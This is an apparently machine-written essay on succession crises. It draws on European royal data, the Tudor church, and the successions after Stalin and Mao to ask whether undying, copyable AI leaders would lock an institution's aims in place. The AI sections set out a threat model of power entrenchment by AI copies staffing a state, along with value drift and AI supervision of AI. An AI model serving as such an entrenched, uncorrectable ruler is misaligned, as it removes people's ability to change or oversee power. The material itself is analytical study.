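# Succession crises and whether copied AI leaders would end them

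## What a succession crisis is, and why it bears on permanent institutions

A succession is the passing of leadership from one holder to the next, as when a king dies and his son takes the crown, or a founder retires and a hired manager replaces her. Political scientists have studied succession mostly in states where one person rules, since a change of ruler there can put everything else in doubt. *Autocratic Succession* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2004) gives three ways one autocrat replaces another: the old ruler lives out his term, retires peacefully, or is forced out.

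A succession crisis is a succession in which rivals dispute who has the claim to lead or in what order the claimants come, or in which the institution's aims are disputed or lost. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, thought every personal dictatorship was bound to have one. He described a cycle of stable rule, then crisis, then either a settlement or the break-up of the political system. He added that people under a dictator begin to act on the coming crisis long before it arrives.

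An institution may lose its founding aims in this way. These are the purposes and rules that its founder or founding group set, such as a vow of poverty or a ban on private ownership of land.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial intelligence could remove this whole source of change. It lists foreign intervention, technological and social changes that favour new values, internal rebellion, and the ageing and death of the people in charge as reasons why the governments of sovereign states have failed to last. An authoritarian regime that wants stability has a problem whenever a leader dies, because the next one may have different views on how to run things. Democracies change more gradually as one generation of voters replaces another. According to the report, "None of this would have to play a role in the future."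 AI systems need not die, because they do not age and, if their owners stored copies in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy them.

The three authors argue that such stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They list past causes only to show that the short lives of past states are weak evidence against long-lived ones in future. The stability they mean is lock-in, in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. They think an institution run by AI and dominant enough to defend itself could hold to its goals for millions of years.

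### What can end when a leader goes

The ruler's line, the regime and the founding aims can each end at a succession, and an argument about one is often mistaken for an argument about another.

The ruler's line is the leader and his family heirs. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can restrain the leader. Many scholars of dictatorship use this definition. A regime survives when the same ruling organisation stays in power, even if its aims change. The aims survive when the institution still pursues what its founders set out to do, whoever leads it.

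An invented case shows that a ruling family, a regime and the regime's aim can each survive without the other two. Marta Veld, a docker, leads a revolt in a small port, drives out the shipowners and sets up a Harbour Council of nine dockworkers, who elect the leader and choose their own replacements. The charter's main aim is that the docks belong to the people who work on them and are never sold. Veld dies after thirty years in charge. Suppose her son buys the loyalty of the harbour guard, dissolves the council and sells the docks to a shipping firm. The family keeps power, but the regime and the aim are gone. Suppose instead that the council passes over the son and elects one of its own members, who follows every rule of procedure and persuades his colleagues that the town needs money more than it needs docks. The council sells them, and the regime continues without the family or the aim.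 Or suppose the council grows corrupt and an uprising overthrows it. The Velds go into exile and an elected assembly takes over. Most of the voters work on the docks, so the assembly refuses to sell them. The people who overthrew Veld's regime have preserved its aim.

Real cases can be sorted in the same way. Islamist militants killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the hope of ending his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's own circle, took over and the regime went on as before. Geddes and her co-authors compiled data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime. A researcher who counts every change of leader as the end of a regime will underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half.

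Changes in aims are harder to count. Geddes and colleagues record a regime change when the basic rules about who belongs to the leadership group change, so a party that dropped its founder's programme but kept power would appear in their data as one unbroken regime. This matters because the argument about AI is ultimately about aims. The philosopher William MacAskill restates that argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. He says he cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular individual or regime does.

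### Naming an heir, or naming nobody

Much of the trouble at successions comes from two problems, and easing one can make the other worse. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) describes both, then tests them on European monarchs.

A ruler cannot govern alone, so he shares his income with generals, ministers or great lords, who have reason to stay loyal while the income lasts. Rebellion is risky for them, since a plotter cannot be sure of winning and the winner will probably get rid of the losers. But once the ruler dies, their income is safe only if they can agree on who comes next. Without an agreed heir, they face a coordination problem because they do not know whom to rally to, so each expects a struggle and plans for it. Some may strike while the ruler is still alive, because the others will rally to whoever succeeds in a coup. Montesquieu noticed that an unclear order of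 succession also raises the stakes, since a contender who expects prison or death if he loses has every reason to try for the throne. The coordination problem weakens loyalty well before the ruler dies, because the older he gets, the less his supporters can rely on his promises of future reward.

Naming an heir tells the ruler's supporters whom they will serve next, but it also creates a crown-prince problem, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1952. The heir will take power when the ruler dies, so he has a motive to remove the ruler early, and his position lets him gather the followers and influence to do it.

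A ruler who strengthens his heir makes the succession safer but also makes a coup by the heir more likely to succeed. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models this trade-off using *S*, the heir's power relative to the ruler's. If the ruler dies, the heir secures the throne with probability min(*S* + *w*, 1), where *w* is the protection that law or custom gives the handover. If the heir rebels while the ruler is alive, he wins with probability min(*S*, 1). If *w* is 0.2, an heir with *S* at 0.3 has a 50 percent chance of inheriting safely and a 30 percent chance of winning if he rebels. If *S* rises to 0.7, those chances rise to 90 and 70 percent.

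In Zhou's model, the ruler watches the heir and may strip him of the title. Knowing this, the heir may rebel out of fear, even if he is not greedy, before he is strong enough to have a good chance. The fear has some basis. Zhou finds 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost the title, and either the monarch who removed them or the next one had 21 of them executed. The danger is greatest in the middle of the relationship, because at the start the heir is too weak to be a threat, and near the end the ruler needs a successor more than he fears one.

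In a recent example, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan stepped down in 2019 after 29 years as president, handed the office to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful allies of his. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) point out in *After Putin* that most authoritarian rulers avoid this risk by refusing to pick a successor. They add that rulers also keep quiet because the elite may hate the choice. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe lost power to his own army after he seemed to be preparing the way for his wife to succeed him.

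Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, model a contest for rulership in which the appointed prince is a powerful threat to the king but can also shield him from other challengers. Which effect is stronger depends on the number and strength of those challengers, and a ruler has to guess at both.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that hereditary rule can prevent succession crises. Under primogeniture, where the eldest child, usually the eldest son, inherits, everybody knows who comes next, which removes the coordination problem. The heir is also a generation younger than the ruler and can be patient, whereas a brother or a general of the ruler's own age cannot. Tullock wrote that "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". Modern dictatorships give the idea some support. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) examined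 258 non-monarchical autocrats who held power after the Second World War. Where the elite had no experience of choosing a ruler through a party, it accepted the ruler's son. Where the ruler had himself risen through a party, his successor mostly came from the party.

Zhou doubts that a fixed order of succession always helps, because the ruler can no longer wait and name someone while that person is still harmless. Even where primogeniture works as Tullock hoped, it settles only who will rule and doesn't make the son want what his father wanted.

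### A leader that need not die

Both problems arise because everyone expects the leader to die. An AI leader that never died would need no heir, so it would have no crown prince to fear, and its supporters would not have to prepare for its death. This is why an AI leader appeals to anyone who wants an institution to last.

The AI need only be human-level, meaning that it can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this artificial general intelligence, and they say that superintelligence does not seem important to their argument. Engineers could copy an AI leader, unlike a human one. A trained AI model's behavior comes from its weights, a very long list of stored numbers that a computer can duplicate without loss. An exact copy is a second instance run from identical weights and, where stated, identical instructions and records.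 MacAskill illustrates the idea with Stalin. If Stalin had been able in the 1950s to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it, and MacAskill thinks this regime could have gone on indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

Copying preserves the leader as it was at the moment of copying. Two exact copies that then read different reports and deal with different people will hold different information, and whether they will also come to want different things is an open question. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot rule out value drift, a change in aims that nobody decided on. To contain it, they propose restarting the AI from its original state and having other AI systems supervise it.

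No AI holds the top post in a state or any other lasting institution today. Governments and firms have given AI systems narrower jobs, and the people above those systems can still overrule them or switch them off. Autocrats use AI heavily for surveillance, but their enforcement still depends on human henchmen, who "can shirk, defect, or disobey" (Lian 2026, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*).

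### How much did succession change?

A leader that never died would add little to an institution's permanence if past successions did little to change institutions' aims. Scholars disagree about how much effect successions had. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) argues that succession could make or break great realms, and that fear of it made long-term investment in government difficult across Europe. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing about totalitarian rule, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

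Yet most autocratic regimes have survived a leader's natural death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that the regime was still intact a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 percent of dictatorships that had a strong party or another institution to manage the handover.

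Part of the gap between 87 and 43 percent reflects differences between the rulers who died naturally in office and the rest. Those who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for the others, and the people around them had repeatedly chosen not to rebel. A coup or a revolt is a sign that the regime is already in trouble. The comparison shows that a natural death rarely breaks a regime, but it doesn't show how the same regimes would have fared under a ruler who never died.

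A ruler who never died could also still lose power in every other way. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that most exits from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitutional rules, and that insiders organised more than two-thirds of those. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among leaders who had lasted twenty years or more after the Cold War, death in office was the most common way to leave power but accounted for only 31 percent of exits. Anders Sandberg similarly estimates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

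Yet these findings and Caplan's claim could all be true. Sandberg's estimate concerns how long a ruler stays in office, and the 79 deaths concern whether the ruling group kept power, while Caplan is talking about what the rulers believed and wanted. Stalin died in office in 1953 and the Communist Party governed until 1991, so a count of regimes would record his death as a successful succession, whether or not his successors governed as he would have wanted.

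## Dynasties: European monarchies, 1000 to 1800

For eight centuries, European kings and nobles tried different rules for replacing a dead ruler, and chroniclers recorded who took each throne and how he lost it. Political scientists have since turned those records into datasets of reigns, depositions and wars. The datasets are good evidence on whether a succession rule kept kings in power and kingdoms intact. They contain almost no information on whether a new king shared his predecessor's aims, which has to be studied through particular reigns.

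### Three ways to find the next king

Around the year 1000, most European states elected their kings or passed the crown from brother to brother. Kokkonen and Sundell found primogeniture in only a few states on the Iberian Peninsula.

In Anglo-Saxon England, the Nordic kingdoms and the Holy Roman Empire, the great men of the kingdom elected the king, usually from within the royal family. This let them choose a grown man who could lead an army. An elected king had no crown prince to fear, but the coordination problem remained. Some kingdoms let the king name his successor instead. Kings put the decision off or changed their minds, and Kokkonen and Sundell blame that sort of ambiguity for the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

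Under brother inheritance, which historians call agnatic seniority, the crown went to the king's eldest brother, then to the younger brothers in turn, and only after the last of them to the eldest brother's eldest son. Poland and Kievan Rus followed this order. It solved the coordination problem, because everybody knew who came next, and he was an adult who could take command at once. But it made the crown-prince problem about as bad as it could be, because the heir was nearly as old as the king and so had a strong reason not to wait for him to die.

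Primogeniture also names one heir, but a much younger one, which was Tullock's reason for recommending it. The averages for Kokkonen and Sundell's 961 monarchs, who ruled 42 states between 1000 and 1800, fit his reasoning:

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
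| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to the successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Left the throne to a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Monarchies followed their succession rules only loosely. Under brother inheritance, just 24 percent of monarchs left the throne to a brother, and under primogeniture about a third left it to someone who was neither a son nor a brother.

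### Did primogeniture make kings safer?

The gap between 16 and 49 percent could be misleading, because primogeniture spread during the same centuries in which European kings were becoming safer anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a count in which murders of monarchs fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth.

To separate the two trends they used a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long people last in some state, such as being alive or being king. It estimates the hazard, the rate at which monarchs still on the throne after *t* years are losing it:

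*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk of being deposed for a monarch who has reigned *t* years, each *x* is a trait such as living under primogeniture, and exp(*b*) is the factor by which that trait multiplies the risk. If 4 in 100 elected kings are deposed in their tenth year and the factor for primogeniture is 0.25, the model predicts that 1 in 100 kings under primogeniture will be deposed in their tenth year. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They included a king who died of natural causes or fighting foreigners in the calculation until his death, but did not count him as deposed.

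Controlling only for the passage of time, the risk of being deposed was 0.25 times as high under primogeniture as under election. Also controlling for parliaments, the branch of Christianity, foreign threats and the age of the state raised the ratio to 0.37, a 63 percent lower risk. Adding whether the previous monarch had been deposed barely changed it, although that control may hide part of the effect, since a bad succession rule may be why the previous monarch fell.

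Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each state only with itself, which rules out the effects of permanent features such as geography. Twelve states changed their succession order during the period, and their risk of deposition was 66 percent lower in years of primogeniture than in years of election. The figure was 79 percent when they used the depositions recorded in a standard reference book on dynasties. Parliaments had halved the risk in comparisons between states but made no measurable difference within them.

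Brother inheritance did worse than election, with 2.6 times the risk on one count of depositions and 10.7 times on the other. Kokkonen and Sundell infer that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one his own age. The direction of the difference is believable, but I would not trust its size, given 124 monarchs and two estimates that far apart. In one of the comparisons between states, the difference was no longer statistically significant after controls were added.

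These findings are observational. A king powerful enough to make his nobles accept his small son as heir may have been too powerful for them to dare overthrow under any rule. Comparing the same state before and after its law changed does not remove this problem, because the king's power may have grown in the same years. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. This excludes laws that nobody obeyed, but it also means that a primogeniture law that collapsed at its first use never counts against primogeniture. They got similar results when they counted long periods of customary primogeniture instead of laws.

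The evidence on sons has a similar weakness. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as monarchs succeeded by sons. This may be because brothers are dangerous heirs, or because people who overthrow a king do not usually crown his son. Kokkonen and Sundell accept that the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Primogeniture was associated with the survival of states as well as kings. Of the 19 states that used it throughout the period, 10 still existed at the end. A foreign power conquered one, Mallorca, and the remaining eight disappeared through unions with other states, mostly because one person had inherited two crowns. All 11 states that kept to election or brother inheritance lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. At first, however, states that adopted primogeniture were more likely to lose their king to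 a foreign enemy, and the advantage appeared only after two or three hundred years.

### Civil war when the king died

In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Kokkonen and Sundell later asked whether successions caused civil wars. Counting wars around successions would not settle this, because a rebellion can kill a king and so cause the succession. They therefore looked at monarchs who died of natural causes, since political crises generally don't determine when such deaths occur. According to the abstract quoted by Opalo, they covered 28 states over 800 years and found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Wars of succession declined drastically where hereditary monarchy replaced elective monarchy.

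The natural deaths are evidence that a king's death endangered the peace. They are weaker evidence that primogeniture reduced that danger, because kings did not adopt primogeniture at random times, even if the timing of their deaths was random.

In twelfth-century England, the death of an heir led to civil war. Henry I's only legitimate son, William, drowned in November 1120 when the *White Ship* sank off the coast of Normandy. Henry married again but had no more legitimate children, so in 1127 he made his barons swear to accept his daughter Matilda as his successor. But no woman had ruled England in her own right, and Henry then married her to Geoffrey of Anjou, whose family the Norman lords regarded as an enemy. When Henry died in December 1135, his nephew Stephen of Blois, who had also sworn the oath, crossed to England and was crowned within about three weeks. Most of the barons accepted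 him as king. Matilda landed with an army in 1139, and fighting continued intermittently until 1153. That year, after his elder son died, Stephen recognised Matilda's son as his heir.

Henry had followed the theory by naming an heir early and in public, and by having the barons swear to accept her. The oath failed because each baron cared less about what he had sworn than about whom the other barons would follow, and it was easier to expect them to follow a crowned king in London than a pregnant countess in Anjou. After that, the barons could switch sides whenever it suited them.

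Primogeniture was still unsettled. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, date its arrival in England to 1066, but the crown did not go to the late king's eldest child in 1087, 1100 or 1135. In 1100, Henry I took it while his elder brother was alive.

### A shortage of sons

Primogeniture required a king to have a son, and the Church made sons scarce by forbidding kings to divorce or have several wives. Kokkonen and Sundell argue in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that these marriage rules also helped primogeniture spread. Kings normally divided their property among their heirs, but an only surviving son inherited everything without anyone being disinherited. The same rules caused many dynasties to die out.

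Lack of a male heir was less of a problem for China's emperors. Yuhua Wang's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, published in Broadstreet, reports that from 221 BC to 1911 the average emperor had 7.57 spouses and 6.97 sons, and more than 80 percent had at least one son. Emperors could also choose among their sons, and only 44.62 percent of those who kept the throne in the family left it to the first-born. Wang finds that emperors lasted about as long in power as European monarchs. After the seventeenth century, fewer than 30 percent of emperors lost the throne by force, compared with around 30 percent of rulers in Europe and almost 60 percent of Islamic rulers in the eighteenth century.

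Wang's earlier paper, *Sons and Lovers* (2018), set out to show that historians had been wrong to think European rulers exceptionally stable. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) cites his work as finding that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than European rulers, but in the later figures the two are roughly equal. It is also uncertain whether sons were the reason for the emperors' stability, since Huang and Yang (2022) give a large role to China's early bureaucracy.

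Wang suggests that the younger sons whom emperors preferred were probably more competent, but he offers no measure of competence. The emperors' freedom to choose also had a drawback, since an emperor who could pick any son could also change his mind. Zhou counts 27 crown princes who lost their position this way.

Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied the families of monarchs in 27 European states and found that relatives, though potential rivals, also protected a king from his nobles. Female relatives lowered the risk of challenges from inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly lowered the risk of challenges from outsiders and of civil war.

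### The cost of taking whoever comes next

A succession rule that everyone can apply in advance has to ignore the heir's ability. The economist Mancur Olson put the chance that a king's son is the best person for the job at near zero. Kokkonen and Sundell agree, but they still think uncertainty about the succession is worse, because nobles can rally in advance around even an incompetent heir as long as they know who it will be.

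It is hard to measure how much harm incapable rulers did, because a king looks clever when his kingdom thrives. Ottinger and Voigtländer started from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded the rulers of 13 European states for mental ability and the states for how well they did in each reign. Across 339 reigns, Woods rated 123 rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable. Since Woods gave both sets of grades, his opinion of a reign may have influenced his opinion of the king. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added two measures that do not depend on his judgement, the change in a state's territory and the change in its urban population.

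They still needed something that made some kings abler than others for reasons unrelated to the condition of the kingdom, and they found it in royal marriages. Europe's dynasties married their cousins and nieces for generations, which lowers the average mental ability of the children, and nobody at the time knew this. The coefficient of inbreeding, which is the chance that a person inherited two copies of the same gene from a common ancestor, is 6.25 percent for the child of first cousins and 25 percent for the child of siblings.

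Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36 percent. About half of that came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from earlier marriages between relatives in his family. He began to talk at four, the age at which he became king, and could not walk until he was eight. Spain declined under him. After generations of such marriages, the family ended with a king who could not produce an heir, and his death in 1700 was followed by the War of the Spanish Succession. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 percent, and Woods thought him enlightened and efficient.

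Across the whole sample, a ruler one standard deviation abler than another gained 16 percent more territory and 14 percent more city population during the reign. Marrying a cousin might affect a kingdom in other ways, such as by sealing an alliance, so Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, which the king's parents had not chosen. The result held. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias in his ratings would have worked against their finding.

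A ruler's ability made almost no difference where a parliament or some other body substantially limited his power. Kingdoms could therefore keep automatic selection and reduce its harm by leaving the king less to decide. The study's finding that rulers matter a great deal applies only to those without such limits, not to kings in general.

Child heirs were another problem. OUPblog gives the example of Henry III of England, who inherited at nine in 1216, during a civil war and a French attempt to take his throne. His regents won the war but had to make repeated concessions to the barons, including new confirmations of Magna Carta.

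In much of Asia, father-to-son succession carried too great a risk of putting a child on the throne. Smith studied more than 300 dynasties between 1000 and 1799 and found that rulers who followed a father-to-son rule reigned for just over 15 years on average, against about 6 for the others. Yet the rule disappeared from most of India, where it had once been common. Smith attributes this to the mounted armies of Inner Asia, whose commanders could easily leave for a better leader. A ruler had to win battles to keep them, which a boy could not do. Smith scored each dynasty from 0 to 2 for its reliance on such cavalry, and each additional point lowered the chance of father-to-son succession by 31 to 36 percentage points. Mounted conquerors also overthrew many dynasties that had used the rule. Primogeniture therefore outcompeted its rivals in Europe, which these armies mostly spared, but not in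 much of Asia.

### Four Tudors and the church of England

Even an undisputed, adult and capable heir may want something quite different from the last ruler. England between 1547 and 1559 is one of the clearest cases, because Henry VIII had founded the Church of England and set its rules, and each of his three children inherited it.

In 1521 the pope gave Henry VIII the title Defender of the Faith for a book against Martin Luther. By 1534 Henry had broken with Rome over the succession, and Parliament had declared him head of the English church. He had a daughter but no legitimate son, and the pope would not end his marriage to Catherine of Aragon. Broadstreet notes that Henry tried to prove the marriage had never been lawful because Catherine was his brother's widow. The church he set up had no pope but kept most of Catholic doctrine, and a law of 1539 made denying the main points of that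 doctrine punishable by death. An act of 1544 fixed the order of succession as his son Edward, his elder daughter Mary and his younger daughter Elizabeth.

They reigned in that order. Edward VI was nine when he became king in 1547, so the men who governed for him began the changes, which he came to support keenly. His government repealed the law of 1539, allowed priests to marry and replaced the Latin Mass with an English prayer book. Mary I took the throne in 1553, had Parliament undo her brother's laws and returned the country to the pope's authority. Her government burned about 280 Protestants. Elizabeth I succeeded her in November 1558, and in 1559 Parliament broke with Rome again and brought back the English service. Nearly all of Mary's bishops refused to accept this and lost their posts, but most parish priests kept theirs.

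None of the three kept Henry's settlement. Edward and Elizabeth kept royal control of the church but dropped much of the doctrine, while Mary kept the doctrine and gave up the control. Kokkonen and Sundell's dataset does not capture most of this. Its religion variable counts a converted state as Protestant from its first Protestant monarch onward, which, read literally, would make Mary's England Protestant.

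The one serious attempt to break the line of succession was meant to keep England Protestant. In 1553 Edward, who was fifteen and dying, drew up a document that passed over both his sisters and left the crown to Jane Grey, a Protestant cousin. His council proclaimed her queen. Edward's Catholic elder sister, Mary, raised supporters in East Anglia, some of them Protestants who thought that the lawful heir should inherit whatever her religion, and the council abandoned Jane after nine days. Hobbes, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, wrote a century later that the right of succession gives a state an "artificial eternity of life". In 1553 it preserved the monarchy but led to the end of Edward's church.

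The Tudors are some evidence against the idea that a ruler who never died would have kept the church as it was. Henry VIII's own reversal was at least as large as any of his children's, and it happened within one reign. But he reversed course because he expected to die and had no son, so a king who needed no heir would have lacked his main motive.

Elizabeth I of England refused to name an heir, telling the Scottish ambassador that the English always "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". She reigned for forty-four years, compared with eleven for Edward and Mary combined. When James VI of Scotland, another Protestant, succeeded her in 1603, he kept her church. By then, hardly anyone under fifty could remember when the Mass had been legal.

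## Revolutionary regimes: the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953 and Mao Zedong on 9 September 1976. For decades, each had dominated a communist party that came to power through revolution. In both countries the party went on ruling, the first successor lost control in under five years, and the leadership dropped much of the late leader's programme. Writers who argue that regimes abandon their aims because their leaders die rely heavily on these two cases.

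### The struggle to succeed Stalin

Stalin had forced the peasants into collective farms and run industry by five-year plans that put steel and weapons ahead of food and clothing. His labour camps and colonies held about two and a half million people when he died. In January 1953 the press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders. The charge was fabricated, and Stalin's closest colleagues feared that a new purge would reach them too.

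Stalin's lieutenants divided up his powers a few hours before he died in March 1953. Georgy Malenkov became premier, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of the police, Vyacheslav Molotov returned to the foreign ministry, and Nikita Khrushchev stayed at the party's central office, which at first seemed a lesser job. Khrushchev organised the others against Beria. Army officers arrested Beria at a Kremlin meeting in June, and a special court had him shot in December. In September Khrushchev became First Secretary of the party, which let him choose the provincial officials who made up much of the Central Committee, the body that formally elected the leadership. He attacked Malenkov for neglecting heavy industry, and in February 1955 the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, forced Malenkov out of the premiership.

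In June 1957 most of the Presidium turned on Khrushchev. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Joseph Torigian, whose book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* covers both successions, explains how Khrushchev survived. He was on good terms with the KGB, the security police, and with the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, a hero of the war against Germany. He gave Zhukov KGB documents about what his rivals had done in Stalin's purges, though he had committed the same crimes himself. Zhukov called an emergency meeting of the Central Committee and opened it by accusing the rivals of wanting to bring the purges back. They were actually trying to stop Khrushchev from becoming a dictator, and Torigian thinks the evidence proves them right about him.

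### The struggle to succeed Mao

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 because he believed the party was turning capitalist. He urged students and workers to attack officials, teachers and people from families with the wrong class background. Peasants farmed in large people's communes, and the state suppressed most private trade and shut out foreign investors.

Hua Guofeng and two groups hoped to succeed Mao. Hua was a little-known official whom Mao had made premier and deputy leader in April 1976. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and three allies, later called the Gang of Four, wanted the Cultural Revolution to continue. The old revolutionaries whom Mao had purged, most prominently Deng Xiaoping, wanted their positions back. Less than a month after Mao's death, Hua had the Gang of Four arrested with the help of the defence minister and the commander of Mao's bodyguard. He then headed the party,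 the army and the government. Deng returned to office in July 1977 and had pushed Hua aside by the end of 1980, though Hua did not formally resign as party chairman until June 1981.

According to Torigian, the contest between Hua and Deng depended on what each man had done in the revolution. Hua had joined the party much later than Deng and had risen quickly during the Cultural Revolution, which the older men hated. Deng had helped direct two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war, and the generals respected him. Deng prepared Hua's removal in meetings with dozens of people while Hua was abroad. Powerful friends advised Hua to fight, and as head of the party and the army he had the means. He refused because he had watched infighting damage the party for decades and did not want more of it.

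### What the heirs dropped

Neither country waited for the struggle to end before it changed course.

| When | What the leadership dropped | Who led at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 1953 | Mass imprisonment for minor offences (an amnesty freed about 1.2 million people) and the case against the doctors | Malenkov, Beria, Khrushchev and Molotov together |
| July–September 1953 | The war in Korea, and the highest taxes and lowest prices imposed on peasants | Malenkov and Khrushchev |
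| May 1955 | Stalin's feud with communist Yugoslavia | Khrushchev and the new premier, Bulganin |
| February 1956 | The claim that Stalin had been a faultless leader | Khrushchev |
| April 1956 | Criminal penalties for leaving a job without permission | Khrushchev |
| August 1977 | The Cultural Revolution | Hua |
| December 1977 | University places by political recommendation instead of examination | Hua |
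| December 1978 | Class struggle as the party's main task | Hua, with Deng gaining on him |
| January 1979 | Inherited labels such as "landlord" for most families | Hua and Deng |
| July 1979–August 1980 | The ban on foreign investment | Deng, with Hua still in office |
| September 1980 | The ban on household farming, at first only in poor areas | Deng, with Hua still in office |
| June 1981 | The claim that Mao had been right about the Cultural Revolution | Deng |

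The Soviet Union changed less deeply than China. Khrushchev and his colleagues kept the collective farms, central planning and one-party rule, and when Hungary tried to leave the Soviet bloc in November 1956, they sent in tanks. They had given up Stalin's methods of rule and described this as a return to Lenin, the founder, but in 1956 the regime had hardly moved from its founding aims of 1917.

China's leaders went further. The party had taken power to end exploitation by landlords and capitalists, but in 1980 it invited capitalists to build factories on its southern coast. By the end of 1983 nearly all peasant households were farming their own plots under contract, and the communes were disappearing.

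### Caplan's argument

In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), extracts of which appeared on Econlib in 2005, Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or merely had bad luck. The main ones did not last very long. Military defeat ended Hitler's. The Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and its ruling party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng let people return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. If these regimes were merely unlucky, a future one could learn from their mistakes and last indefinitely.

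Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". He argues that a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn about freer and richer rivals to keep up with them. Those leaders then see how other people live and lose faith in the system they are going to run. A state that closed itself off would protect their faith but fall dangerously behind. He therefore worries most about any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and about world government, which would leave no richer country to look at.

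In Econlib's *The Idea Trap*, Caplan disputes the rival explanation that communist leaders changed their policies because the policies failed. Communist governments rarely abandoned a failed socialist policy and often responded to failure with something more radical, as when disappointment with the Soviet model inspired Mao's Great Leap Forward. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms in the 1980s, living standards in the Soviet bloc were low by Western standards but higher than they had ever been. Caplan argues that if failure were enough to end the system, the system would have ended seventy years earlier.

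In a later Bet On It post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions favour bloodthirsty believers who will take any risk, while stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. One of his readers suggested that a dictator also kills off anybody nearly as ruthless as himself, so only milder men are left to succeed him. Caplan counts Gorbachev among the cautious careerists, and thinks he did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until the system could be saved only by mass murder, which he was too squeamish to order.

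Neither mechanism fits 1953 well. Khrushchev and his colleagues freed the doctors a month after Stalin's death, but he did not see the United States until 1959. They already knew what purges were like. The men who replaced Stalin and Mao were not cautious latecomers either. Khrushchev joined the party in 1918 and Deng in the 1920s. Caplan says that China was "amazingly lucky" to get Deng, and wonders whether Deng lost his faith when Red Guards crippled his son. That may be true, but it explains the change by chance and one man's grief, not by Caplan's theory about generations.

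The point about rich countries fits China in 1978 better. That May a vice-premier, Gu Mu, led a group of officials around Western Europe for five weeks, and in October Deng rode a high-speed train in Japan. Both men came home worried about how far behind China was. But the leadership had declared the Cultural Revolution over in 1977, so what they saw abroad can better explain why China chose a new programme than why it rejected the old one. And seeing a richer country does not always weaken a communist's faith. Deng became a communist in France, where he worked in factories in the 1920s. Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and wondered why people there lived better, is the clearest example of what Caplan describes.

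### Did the winners bring the change?

Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* that Khrushchev and Deng won the struggles to succeed Stalin and Mao through intrigue and by gaining the support of the army and the security services. In many other accounts, each was a reformer who defeated a defender of the old order because the rest of the leadership preferred his policies. Torigian thinks this version comes largely from the winners.

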